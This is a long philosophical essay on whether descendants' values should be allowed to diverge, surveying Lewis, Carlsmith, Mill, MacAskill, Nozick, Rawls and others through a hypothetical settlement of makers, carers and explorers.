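In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis gives a different reason for restraint. He argues that each new power over nature is also a power that some people have over others. If one generation could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased, it would rule everyone who came later. Lewis imagines a generation doing this in the hundredth century AD. Later people might have wonderful machines, but that generation would already have decided how they would use them. Within that generation, a few hundred "conditioners" would decide for everybody else.

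Lewis wouldn't have let descendants choose any values they liked, either. He believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao, and he approved of parents who handed it on. He compared these parents to "old birds teaching young birds to fly", and they answered to the same standard as their children. The conditioners can produce any kind of conscience, so they can't consult conscience about which kind to produce. That leaves them with no standard to answer to and only their own impulses to guide them.

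In *On the Abolition of Man* (2024), Carlsmith rejects Lewis's view that shaping later people's values must be tyranny unless an objective morality guides it. He distinguishes creating someone from altering someone who already exists. If you create Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice, who would have loved paperclips, you haven't broken into Alice's house and changed her brain. Bob is no less free because you foresaw his choices. He can think for as long as he likes, nobody threatens him, and he would have the same abilities if chance had produced him. Carlsmith also denies that people who shape later values would have only impulses to guide them. Someone can refuse to create people indifferent to beauty simply because she loves beauty.

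He still thinks such power is open to abuse. A dictator might fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. None of the copies would object, but their contentment wouldn't excuse him.

Young children are a harder case because they already exist but have no settled values for a parent to respect. Whoever raises them has to shape them to some extent. Refusing would leave the job to other people or to chance, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think either is always better. He is stricter about shaping adults, and would not use force to reprogram a law-abiding woman who stacks boxes of paperclips in her back yard, however odd her values.

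By that standard, nobody may forcibly alter the adult makers. But if the assembly leaves the makers alone, their children still won't get to choose their own values, because their parents will choose for them. Parents who breed children to love output, and to breed the same love into their own children, have the power that Lewis feared, though over one calling instead of all humanity. Anyone who wants descendants to choose their own values would have to limit what parents can fix in their children, at least enough that the children can later change their minds.

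## The case for moral diversity as a good

People who value moral diversity hope that their descendants will choose different values from one another. This goes further than leaving descendants free to choose, which a person can do while hoping that they all choose the same values. Some people who value diversity think a community does better when its members care about different things. Others think the variety is good in itself, even if nobody gains from it. In a settlement of carers and makers, a carer who accepted only the first reason would want to know how the makers' love of output helps the settlement, while a carer who accepted the second might be glad of it whether or not it helps.

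### What moral specialists do for everyone else

The philosophers Olivia Bailey and C. Thi Nguyen argue that moral diversity is useful, for reasons Schwitzgebel summarises in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*. People who care intensely about different things achieve more between them, since some will try to cure cancer while others help the homeless or protest against an unjust government. Some people will also explore unusual moral views. Most of these will be mistaken, but a few may prove to be advances, as the first abolitionists' view did. Diversity also lets people adopt moral priorities that suit their temperaments, whether they thrive in battle, caregiving or solitary work.

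In the outline by Nguyen and Bailey, Nguyen borrows an argument from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. If every scientist worked on the theory with the most evidence, nobody would pursue the less likely ones. Similarly, if every good person worked on the most important cause, nobody would write the music that activists need when they come home.

Nguyen wants to defend a moral diversity that goes deeper than an ordinary division of labour, in which a songwriter could agree that justice matters more than music and write songs because she is good at it. His best reason is that people can rely on a fixed character. One of his graduate advisers adjusted comments to his mood, while the other was blunt about everything wrong with his papers, so he knew whom to visit when he felt low and whom to visit when he needed the truth. He admits that roles could sometimes provide the same benefit,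 since a spontaneous person can learn to follow rules strictly at the office. Doctors are a more convincing example. He thinks that, ideally, it would never occur to a doctor to harm someone for the greater good. Patients might reasonably trust such a doctor more than one who considered it every time and always decided against it.

Nguyen and Bailey distinguish three claims of increasing strength: that moral diversity is acceptable for now but something to overcome, that it is the best arrangement for people with limited minds, and that it is the ideal for any beings even minimally like us. They would most like to defend the third, though they say they have no conclusive argument for it. The difference matters for future people. If people specialise morally only because nobody has time to learn every kind of moral sensitivity, enhancement could remove the need to specialise, but it couldn't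 do so if some virtues exclude others. For example, someone who is always morally serious can't also be the friend who takes things lightly, even if enhancement makes her cleverer.

### Why populations contain several moral temperaments

In *Evolution and Moral Diversity* (2012), the philosopher Tim Dean offers an evolutionary explanation for existing moral variety. He starts from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. Each player gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both exploit. If only one exploits, the exploiter gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The game requires that *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, and also that 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploitation.

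Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a group of unconditional cooperators, everyone gets 3 a round, but a single exploiter who joins them gets 5. If higher payoffs mean more children, exploiters will spread until there are few cooperators left to exploit. More suspicious players can then do better. No single fixed strategy is safe from every invader, and simulations often produce a changing mixture of strategies. In one simulation Dean describes, a core of very cooperative strategies survives behind a "shield" of suspicious ones.

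Dean suggests that natural selection similarly kept several psychological types in human populations because each type does better when it is rare. He points to evidence that personality is heritable and predicts political attitudes. People who are very open to new experience tend to be liberal, and very conscientious people tend to be conservative. In *Diversity and Disagreement*, Feltz and Cokely report that heritable personality traits often predict philosophical disagreements too. But Dean acknowledges that researchers still need to test his hypothesis directly on moral judgements.

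If he is right, he has explained why moral variety lasts, but not shown that it is good. The same process preserves exploiters, and the suspicious types are useful largely because exploiters exist. Still, his account suggests that breeding a whole population to be trusting and kind would be risky, because one ruthless family might easily exploit them.

The old mixture also corrected itself to some extent, because a type that became too common lost its advantage. Parents who choose their children's traits to suit a calling could weaken that correction, since makers might keep having maker children no matter how many makers there already were.

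### Experiments in living, and who judges them

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should try different ways of life, which he called "experiments of living", because nobody yet knows which are best. He expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice, but thought human life would stagnate without them. He called diversity a good "until mankind are much more capable" of seeing all sides of the truth, so this argument would no longer apply if people became that capable.

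Mill had another argument with no such time limit. People need different moral environments, and a way of life that invigorates one person can crush another. He thought fitting a man with a life was no easier than fitting him with a pair of boots. That is a good reason to let existing makers live as makers. It doesn't show that anyone should create people who need unusual lives, because parents who can design their children could instead give them all the same needs.

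Mill credited Europe's progress to its many different paths. People on each path were usually intolerant and would have liked to force everyone else onto it, but they rarely succeeded for long, and in time each group accepted the good things the others had to offer. On this account, diversity helped Europeans partly because no group could gain lasting control over the rest. A future group with much better means of control might end its neighbours' experiments before anyone could learn from them.

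MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* extends Mill's argument to the period before any values become fixed. In passages quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill imagines a "long reflection", in which people are safe from catastrophe and spend perhaps many centuries working out what a good society would be. Until they finish, they should prevent even small lock-ins and, if possible, increase cultural and political diversity. He has since written about a similar intermediate stage, which he calls "viatopia". Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* lists measures he favours, including free speech, fairly free migration and charter cities, which are new cities with their own rules. He also suggests limits on how populous any one country can become. A society isn't morally better because it grows faster than its neighbours, so he wants values to spread through reason,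 reflection and empathy.

Hanson favours the experiments but objects to this way of choosing a winner. He doubts that reasoning moves values much, and he thinks that any power strong enough to restrain competition while everyone reflects could also impose its own values. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must fix some institutions in place to stop anyone fixing values more thoroughly. Hanson thinks MacAskill still underestimates the danger, and guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulators than under open competition.

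Hanson's alternative also has problems, some of which he describes himself. He writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones and then to one dominant elite culture, and that wealth and peace have left cultures little pressure to adapt. In October 2026, he warned on his blog *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find a way to drive adaptation without mass death and fragmentation.

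Competition also shows only which values help a group grow, but MacAskill wants to know which are worth having. Reflection at least addresses that question, although the people reflecting already have values of their own. Migration isn't a neutral test, even though people can leave places they dislike, because a maker whose parents bred her to love output would happily stay in a town that offered nothing else.

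### Whether variety is good in itself

Schwitzgebel thinks diversity would be good even if it had no useful effects. He asks readers what they would hope exists on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that nobody here will ever see or affect. He expects them to prefer life to bare rock, and reefs, forests and many kinds of animal to microbes alone. He also expects them to prefer that some of the inhabitants make art, tell jokes and wonder about the stars. He hopes these beings would disagree about intellectual, aesthetic and ethical questions, sometimes bitterly though not genocidally, and pursue an enormous variety of projects.

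Schwitzgebel acknowledges that he has only described this vividly, not argued for it. His diverse planet also has more skills, passions and projects than the uniform one, and these may be what makes it attractive, rather than its range of moral opinions. The people of a planet could paint, farm and explore in many different ways but all agree that cruelty is wrong. Adding a nation that admires cruelty would increase the planet's moral diversity, but few people would hope for that. Schwitzgebel could exclude the cruel nation, since he defends diversity only within the bounds of reasonable disagreement. But then he seems to value variety among good or defensible views rather than moral diversity as such.

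In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Seth Baum and Andrea Owe (2024), two researchers associated with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, try to isolate diversity more strictly. They imagine that the universe is about to vanish and that one sealed capsule will survive. They would rather fill it with a cup, a ball and a shoe than with three cups. That preference might come from the objects' connection with human civilisation, so they replace the objects with three unknown kinds of thing that have never existed. Then they let chance decide what goes in. They still hope for one of each, and they conclude that some diversity is good in itself.

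A reader who feels nothing about three unknown objects won't be persuaded. Baum and Owe would also prefer people with different moral views in the capsule, but they assume that everyone there lives equally well no matter who the others are. In the settlement, people's values affect how they treat one another and how they use the steel.

Baum and Owe then ask how much diversity matters compared with other goods. They imagine a genie who offers to arrange the whole universe in the morally best way, which might mean repeating whatever pattern of matter produces the most wellbeing, with almost no variety. One of the two would accept the repetition and use diversity only to break ties. The other would give up a little wellbeing for more variety.

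They also discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Neil Levy, in which a machine painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority culture into members of the majority. The converts may well be better off, yet something seems to have been lost. Levy points out that losing one of many cultures barely reduces diversity, so diversity can't fully explain the loss. The same goes for the makers. If the last of them cheerfully took up nursing, a carer might feel sad because the makers' craft was worth something, even if she didn't value diversity at all.

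Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts much more weight on variety. In *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, an interview with Laurenson (2020), he hopes for a future like a coral reef, with many posthuman offshoots competing and cooperating in strange ways. He dreads a future that becomes "eternally homogenous, painful, or bad". He doubts that anyone can remove all the suffering from such a diverse future, but he thinks it would be worth having anyway. Even people who love variety may not want more variety among bad things. When Baum and Owe imagine a capsule holding three people in excruciating pain, they tentatively prefer that all three suffer the same kind of pain.

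### The Saturation View

In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill (2026) builds variety into a theory of which populations are better than others, an idea he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He starts with two worlds that contain the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply that it is worse.

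Under the Pareto principle, a world is better if some people are better off and nobody is worse off. Raising everybody in Variety to the welfare of its best-off member, without changing anything else about their lives, would therefore create a better world. That world would have as many people at each level of welfare as Homogeneity, so the two would be equally good under the principle of anonymity. Together, the principles imply that Homogeneity is better than Variety. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by applying both principles only when the variety of lives stays the same.

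His own theory gives less and less weight to extra welfare of a kind that already exists in abundance. In a simplified version, let *p* be the total positive welfare that reaches one type of experience and *n* the total negative welfare. The value of a world is then

*V* = Σ φ(*p*) − Σ φ(*n*), where φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1),

with each sum taken over all the types. Twelve units of welfare concentrated in one type are worth 12/13, or about 0.92. Spread evenly over four types, the same twelve units are worth 4 × 3/4 = 3. The theory also lets each experience contribute to similar types nearby, so that trivial differences don't count as real variety. In MacAskill's example with nine types, a world of copies is always worth less than 6, while a varied one can approach 9.

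MacAskill prefers to count experiences, so a difference in values matters only if it makes people's experiences different. A maker's delight in a clever new valve might be an experience that no carer ever has, but the valve itself adds nothing to the total value. The theory would also make little difference to a settlement of a few thousand people, because MacAskill wants value to rise almost in proportion to welfare until there are vast numbers of near-copies.

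Diversity would matter much more to a civilisation that could fill galaxies with one kind of mind. In his replies to comments, MacAskill says that even a joyful and highly varied future could miss most of the possible value if it had only human-inspired lives and no inhuman or alien-like ones. That would be a strong reason not to keep our descendants similar to us. He adds that every group might choose the same kind of life because it is best for them, even though everyone would prefer a more varied world. They would then have a reason to coordinate on living differently.

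The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies that few of us would want to repeat our best moment forever, even if we never got bored, and that the same preference should apply across lives. His reply works only if separate people are morally like parts of one life. Many people will reject that, because someone given a worse life for the sake of variety doesn't get to enjoy other people's lives.

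Suffering is a bigger problem for the theory, as MacAskill acknowledges. If suffering also counts for less once there is plenty of it, adding more of the same kind to a sufficiently terrible world would hardly matter. If suffering keeps its full weight, a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. *The Reified Referent*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that valuing variety could also encourage people to widen the range of experience between the very good and the very bad. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the idea of a fixed map of experiences. Its argument, which recalls Mill, is that people find out what is worth caring about only by living their lives.

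### Terminal values, mistakes and limits

Most arguments that moral diversity is useful require only that people have different priorities. Nguyen and Bailey also welcome disagreement about goals, such as whether the best world would contain many arguing groups or one peaceful one. Even in those disagreements, each side can usually see something good in what the other wants.

A difference in terminal values can be useful too, but less reliably. While the settlement is short of pumps, a maker who loves output for its own sake is useful because she will happily do the dull work that others avoid. Once the storehouse is full, she wastes steel by making more. The community benefits from her terminal value only while it coincides with what other people need.

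It is also strange to want people to hold mistaken moral views. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post used trolley cases, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several, to ask whether anyone can in good faith hope that some people will choose wrongly if there is a right answer. Schwitzgebel points out in his essay that many dilemmas have no single best answer, but this doesn't help with the ones that do. Mill can tolerate mistakes while people are still searching for the answer, but the case for having people live by a wrong one becomes much weaker once they have good reason to think they have found the right one. Slavery is an example, since nobody now wants a few people to own slaves for the sake of variety.

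Nguyen suggests that a community's right response may be a mixture of different responses. Perhaps it should have some people who forgive repentant racists and others who refuse to. The community could then respond rightly even if every member wrongly believed that everyone should do as she does. This would justify a good deal of disagreement, but only where the mixture produces better results than agreement would.

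These arguments give a community little reason to want members who value only paperclips. Other people would learn little from such a life, because they can already predict how it would turn out. If a person with these values enjoyed her paperclips, she would add a new kind of experience to the world, and being so unusual would add to its diversity by Baum and Owe's definition. Each of a thousand more people like her would add far less variety but use just as much material. The case for diversity might therefore support having a few such people, but how much power they should have is a separate question.

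Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. Bailey and Nguyen exclude Nazis, and Schwitzgebel excludes unreasonable views, but a slaveholding majority would have called the abolitionists unreasonable. Mill draws the line at injury to others, which limits what people do, so the majority doesn't have to approve of anyone's values. But people with different values will disagree about what counts as an injury. A carer may think that parents injure a child by breeding her to be indifferent to music, while the parents think they have spared her a distraction.

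People might agree on a limit and still not enforce it. *Moral Diversity Fosters Cultural Looseness and Reduces Norm Policing* (2026) argues that members of morally diverse communities may be more tolerant of deviant behaviour and less inclined to enforce norms. That tolerance would protect harmless eccentrics and occasional moral pioneers, but it could also protect a family quietly taking more than its share of the steel.

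## The case for differing members under shared rules

A family that takes more than its share of steel breaks the settlement's rules whether it wants the steel for pumps, toys or a clinic. The assembly can stop the theft without judging what the family cares about. People who favour moral difference under shared rules would handle most moral disagreement this way. They would let members differ even in their terminal values, but the rules and powers that steer the community mustn't depend on any one group. If the makers doubled in number, or the carers lost interest in caring, the courts and the assembly should carry on much as before.

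Even Nesov accepted a version of this, allowing that a single authority could host agents with other preferences. He thought the future could stay on a good course and that these agents might even improve it. He didn't count this as drift, because the authority's values would still determine the overall outcome. Similarly, a landlord who loves gardens can let a flat to someone who hates them, as long as the tenant has no say over the garden.

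The arrangement is only as good as the authority's values, and nobody living under it could correct those values if they were mistaken. Political philosophers have mostly looked instead for shared rules that the people living under them can uphold together.

### What three political theories hold fixed

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks readers to imagine one society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and does not believe there could be one. He proposes a framework in which people may found any kind of community but may not force others into it. People always keep the freedom to join and leave communities, but the communities themselves can be strict. They may restrict books or sexual behaviour, and a commune may refuse to let a member keep her own earnings while she stays.

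Nozick also argues that even if one kind of society is best for everyone, people are too complicated for anyone to design it by thought alone, so they have to try out many communities and leave or change the ones they dislike. Unlike biological evolution, this process lets people easily return to a kind of community they had discarded when conditions change.

The framework rests on an idealised model in which anyone can imagine a world into existence and its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A world is stable only if it contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off by themselves. A tyrant's world fails this test, because everyone else would be better off without him. Nozick admits that in real life communities get in one another's way, moving is expensive, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He also recognises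 that telling someone to leave is harsher than telling her not to join, because she may have friends there and have spent much of her life there.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) argues that people can reach the same political principles from different moral views. In his example, one citizen has a religious faith that teaches toleration, another follows the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill, and a third thinks political values are normally reason enough on their own to support the principles. All three support the same basic liberties for different reasons.

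Rawls contrasts this with a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. His test for a real consensus is whether each group would keep supporting the principles if it became dominant. In the settlement, the makers pass this test only if they would still respect the carers' rights after coming to outnumber them.

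The political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks for less agreement in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures society as many communities, like islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He treats freedom of association, including the freedom to leave, as fixed and bases it on liberty of conscience. In his view, the communities needn't share principles of justice, and no central authority should try to make them liberal.

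None of these theories addresses whether the makers' goal is worth pursuing. Kukathas would give them the most freedom to run their own affairs, and Rawls would do the most to protect a dissatisfied maker who stayed. Because all three callings draw on one supply of energy, the makers can't simply separate from the others. Freedom to leave would protect individual makers and carers, but the settlement would still need something closer to Rawls's shared principles to decide how to divide the energy.

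### Viatopia

A community could follow fair rules for thousands of years and still achieve very little. MacAskill's idea of viatopia gives the rules a further purpose without specifying what the final society should be like. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill defines viatopia as a state of society on track for a future at least 90 per cent as good as the best one available. He developed the idea for a world with artificial minds more capable than people, but it applies to any powerful society that is uncertain about its values.

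MacAskill compares such a society to a traveller lost in the wilderness. She could guess the way home or deal with each shortage as it came up, but she might do better to climb to higher ground and look around. He thinks designers of utopias have usually guessed wrong, and that people who only fix one problem at a time have no way to decide which problems matter most.

MacAskill wants many moral views to survive, partly because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong one, even after reflection. The people who win total power are often worse than average, and once they have it, nobody argues with them as an equal. He also doubts that everyone will come to agree, and mainly hopes that people with good values, even if they are a small minority, will keep enough power to bargain with everyone else. So even someone who is certain of her own morality has a selfish reason to protect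 minorities, because she may belong to one later.

MacAskill's model is the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. As he recalls, about forty people debated there for three months and settled on a set of procedures. They mainly fixed in place a method that left room for debate and change. Some people who worry about catastrophes would prefer a few powerful actors, or even one, to guide everyone through a dangerous period. MacAskill takes that view seriously but thinks it makes a near-best future unlikely.

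Wiblin asked whether viatopia was a vacuous idea. MacAskill replied that he intended it as a framework for organising thought, and that it does change priorities, since avoiding a permanent mistake can matter more than getting benefits quickly. His answer is fair, but the definition is still hard to apply. An assembly can check whether power is widely spread and whether dissenters can speak, but to check whether the settlement is on track for a near-best future, it needs some idea of what such a future contains.

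The argument also mainly protects views that might turn out to be right. A carer could accept it, still feel sure that the ten-thousandth unused pump is worthless, and so need some other reason to leave its maker alone.

### Respecting people whose goal seems worthless

Carlsmith offers such a reason in *Being nicer than Clippy*. He imagines a liberal society like ours that also contains a growing sect whose members are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but mainly want to spend their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television while drunk, and Carlsmith sees no reason for a liberal to treat making paperclips differently. He calls a preference about what other people do within their own sphere a "meddling preference", and liberal rules exist partly to stop people from enforcing such preferences on one another.

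People usually have two fears about an agent with alien values. It might kill them and take what they own, or it might gain power and fill the future with something worthless. A paperclip maximiser does both, but an agent with better taste could still be a killer. Carlsmith points out that a mind that wanted only to produce as much pleasure as possible could also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient use of matter. Either agent would be safe to live with if it respected other people's boundaries, which it could do while still loving paperclips or pleasure.

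Carlsmith thinks that a visitor to a peaceful civilisation devoted to paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness, should probably leave it mostly alone. He wouldn't extend this to torture in a private back yard, because the victim has boundaries too. He also makes the practical argument that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for force, the more they commit themselves to either constant coercion or uniformity. Secure boundaries spare groups the losses of fighting, and tolerant societies attract talented people. These benefits are greatest between groups of roughly equal power, so they do little to protect a weak group from a neighbour that could easily crush it.

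Carlsmith then imagines the sect becoming powerful. Its members are cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else, and their honest trade makes the whole society richer. Within a few decades, they will have more power than all the other groups combined. Everyone knows that they will go on obeying the law. Other people will keep back yards that are enormous by today's standards, but nearly everything else in the reachable universe will become paperclips.

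He considers this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it gives others a reason to compete with the sect for unclaimed territory, not the right to use force that they would have against an invader. He also accepts that a society could respect property, law and democratic procedure while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from it. The sect broke no law and captured no court, so the two-level view needs a condition about power as well as rules.

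### What the makers may do

Makers who love output for its own sake may use their own steel for pumps that nobody needs. A carer who wants to stop them has a meddling preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick held in his later work that a society should use coercion only to make people respect one another's negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked or robbed. Makers can easily respect those rights.

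It's less clear how much steel the makers own. Carlsmith admits that liberals have no settled view of taxation or of how things become property. Rawls's principles guarantee every citizen the material means she needs to use her liberties, so the assembly could tax the makers to keep a clinic open for people who couldn't pay. Nozick lets a commune share everything among its members but denies that a nation may force one community to support another.

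Unclaimed resources matter more in the long run. If each new ore field goes to whoever can mine it fastest, the makers may rise as Carlsmith's sect did. The assembly could prevent this by dividing the fields among the callings before anyone starts digging, and everyone could keep the pumps they already own.

The makers may also recruit. Nozick distinguishes "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one kind of community, from "missionary" ones, who hope to persuade everyone but won't use force. His framework allows missionaries. Makers could open workshops, preach the beauty of a full storehouse and invite carers to join them. But they wouldn't be allowed to hide from their apprentices what life is like elsewhere, because a person can't freely choose among communities she has never heard of.

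An adult carer might go further and ask a clinic to make her love output and never doubt it again. Nozick held that people may bind themselves by contract in ways a government couldn't impose, which seems to favour letting her. But if thousands did the same, the settlement would contain a large group whom no one could persuade to reconsider. An assembly that wanted to be able to correct its mistakes could reasonably require the procedure to be reversible.

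Whether makers may create new members who share their goal is a harder question. In Nozick's model, someone could imagine a world whose inhabitants want nothing more than to live there, even as "abject slaves". They would never leave, so no other community could attract them with better terms. Nozick therefore forbids the creator to describe people in a way he knows will give them this desire. He wrote the restriction for imaginary worlds and doesn't apply it to parents, but parents who can choose their child's temperament are in much the same position as the creator.

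His remarks on actual genetic engineering are more permissive. He favours a "genetic supermarket", where parents order traits for their children within moral limits, because no central authority decides what people will be like. He also describes how a government could keep the numbers of boys and girls equal by having clinics pair each couple who want a boy with a couple who want a girl. The settlement could adapt this to stop one calling from outgrowing the rest. Makers could have children with a taste for craft, provided that the children could come to prefer another life and that makers didn't become numerous enough to control the settlement. The same limits would apply to carers who select for empathy and explorers who select for love of solitude.

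Nesov's authority could house the makers without giving them a vote, but Carlsmith gives a reason to let them have one. He discusses Yudkowsky, who once suggested that a very powerful artificial mind should carry out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Yudkowsky included all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith argues that the same fairness may extend to other minds that already share the world with us. If having different values were enough to exclude them, it would exclude many humans too, and eventually everyone except the people in charge.

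So the makers should vote, but no majority should be able to decide certain matters. Rawls would take the basic liberties off the political agenda, so that no party could propose bringing back slavery or abolishing freedom of conscience. In the settlement, this would stop a majority of makers from conscripting the carers, and a majority of carers from outlawing surplus pumps. Changing the basic rules could also require a majority within each calling, so that the makers couldn't rewrite them just by having more children. But each calling could then block a reform that everyone else needed, and the requirement wouldn't protect people who belonged to none of the three.

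### When the people who uphold the rules change

The main objection is that the members themselves must uphold the shared rules, so changes in their values can weaken the rules too. A ban on slavery does little once judges, guards and voters stop objecting to slavery. A defender of close inheritance could say that the two-level view has only moved the problem. People would not have to pass on all of human morality, but they would have to pass on whatever makes them keep the rules, and that might be just as easy to lose.

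Rawls's test doesn't settle this by itself, because he claims that each group will support the principles through any shift in power as long as it doesn't revise its views. The makers did revise theirs, so a consensus that would last if they won an election might still break down if their grandchildren come to believe something else.

Rawls has a better answer in his account of how a truce can grow into a consensus. Most people's moral views are fairly loose, and people rarely work out how their political principles follow from them. They can live under fair rules, see the good the rules do, and become loyal to them directly. If the rules later conflict with their wider views, they may change the wider views. Rawls suggests that some religions came to accept toleration in this way, because it's hard to believe that people you have long cooperated with on fair terms are damned. Loyalty to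 the rules could therefore outlast the beliefs that first led people to accept them. For example, a maker's granddaughter might see no point in medicine and still think it unfair to take the clinic's steel.

This answer assumes, as Rawls does, that people can acquire a sense of fairness and will do their part when they trust others to do theirs. That is reasonable for ordinary humans, but parents who choose their children's traits could make it less true. Rawls also compares tolerance and the willingness to compromise to capital, which loses value unless people keep renewing it by acting on it. Loyalty to the rules could therefore fade even if nobody altered anyone's genes.

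The two-level view therefore requires nearly everyone to have enough sense of fairness to keep the rules even when they would gain by breaking them, and it must forbid parents to remove that capacity. This is far less than Yudkowsky wanted to pass on, and it leaves plenty of room for people who love pumps. Relying on this sense of fairness is also safer if all three callings share the work of judging and guarding. Carers and explorers may then notice and resist when the makers' sense of fairness starts to fail, though they won't if all three drift the same way.

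### Whether the rules are neutral

Another objection is that rules which look impartial favour some values over others. Private property suits makers, who value things that can be owned and accumulated, better than carers, who look after sick people who often can't pay. Freedom to leave suits explorers but weakens a community that can flourish only if everyone stays. Equal votes favour whichever group has the most children.

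The theories' defenders admit much of this. Carlsmith says that his liberal norms aren't fully neutral and that deciding where they stop probably requires specifically human values. Rawls tries to keep the rules clear of religious and philosophical disputes but accepts that this won't always work. If someone believes that a whole people's salvation is worth a civil war, a defender of equal liberty may have to deny that salvation requires one, though Rawls would make as few such claims as possible. He also doubts that utilitarianism can join the consensus without some revision, because restricting a few people's liberty might sometimes produce the most welfare.

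Nozick gives the best reply in his defense of the minimal state. He argues that a rule that benefits some people more than others is unfair only if it has no independent justification. A ban on theft is bad for thieves, but nobody thinks this counts against it. In the settlement, people in all three callings can see the point of a rule against taking one another's steel, since they all have steel to lose. A rule that only carers may be judges has no such justification, even if carers believe they make the best judges.

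The reply is weaker where the justification depends on disputed values. The limit on what parents may fix in their children rests on the view that a child's freedom to choose another life matters more than her parents' wish to pass on their own. Makers might sincerely disagree, and see no loss in a daughter who could never enjoy music. A carer who supports the limit should admit that it favors her own values. She can still offer makers' children the same protection against carers who would breed the love of craft out of them, and offer makers the right to argue for a different rule. That won't satisfy everyone, and Nozick concedes that imperialistic utopians will oppose his framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them.

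## Whether reflection would bring diverging groups back together

If everyone came to share the same values, imperialistic utopians would have nobody to force their values on. Some people expect this to happen peacefully because they think anyone who reflects for long enough, with good information and arguments, will reach the same conclusions, whatever values they started with. Agreement reached in this way is called moral convergence.

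If convergence is likely, moral divergence would probably be temporary and do fairly little harm. The settlement would waste some steel on surplus pumps for a few generations, until either the makers or the carers came to see that the other group was right. If convergence is unlikely, the traits that a few early parents choose could shape what their descendants value for as long as the settlement lasts.

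### Why present agreement is weak evidence

Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that this agreement may not last. With much more power over people's lives, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure might aim for a uniform bliss in which nobody wants much. Someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want would find those lives empty. Two groups could make the same improvements for centuries before reaching one they disagree about.

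People also have practical reasons to agree with their neighbours. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy in the nineteenth century, until heavy pressure from the US government led its president to announce a revelation against it in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Makers who depend on the carers' clinic might come to share the carers' opinions in a similar way, and stop sharing them once they no longer needed the clinic.

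Besides, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people who reflect to two walkers who leave the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. A footnote to Forethought's essay models reflection as two independent random walks on a plane. Each view's expected distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the square root of time, and the expected distance between the two views is √2 times that. People who reflected for a hundred times as long would end up about ten times as far apart, whereas if their views moved in straight lines, they would end up a hundred times as far apart.

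In the model, nothing draws the walkers together, but whether this is true of people is the point in dispute. People hear one another's arguments, and if good reasons kept pulling everyone back towards the same views, the distance between them would eventually stop growing.

The spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery are possible evidence of such a pull, but Moorhouse and MacAskill offer other explanations. Liberal countries may have happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, liberal values may suit industrial economies, or countries that trade may find it useful to be alike. None of these would keep values converging under very different conditions. Values may not even be converging now. Forethought cites Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), which found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on issues such as divorce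 and euthanasia grew over 40 years, though Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't vetted the study.

Much past moral progress also depended on protests by the people being wronged. Chickens can't protest, and neither could minds designed to enjoy servitude. If some makers bred apprentices who loved being overworked, the settlement would have to notice the wrong without any complaints from them.

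### What moral realism and anti-realism imply

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider convergence more likely if realism is right, because there would be truths for people to discover by reflecting. But for the groups to converge, people would have to act on these truths as well as believe them. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe stealing is wrong without being any less willing to steal. If they are right, all the makers might conclude that unused pumps are worthless and keep making them, much as many people believe they should give more to charity and don't.

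Internalists think that a sincere moral belief always motivates to some degree. If they are right, people have a reason to avoid moral beliefs that would change what they care about, even though internalism sounds more hopeful about bringing groups back together. For example, a maker who suspects that an argument would end her love of output may not want to hear the rest of it.

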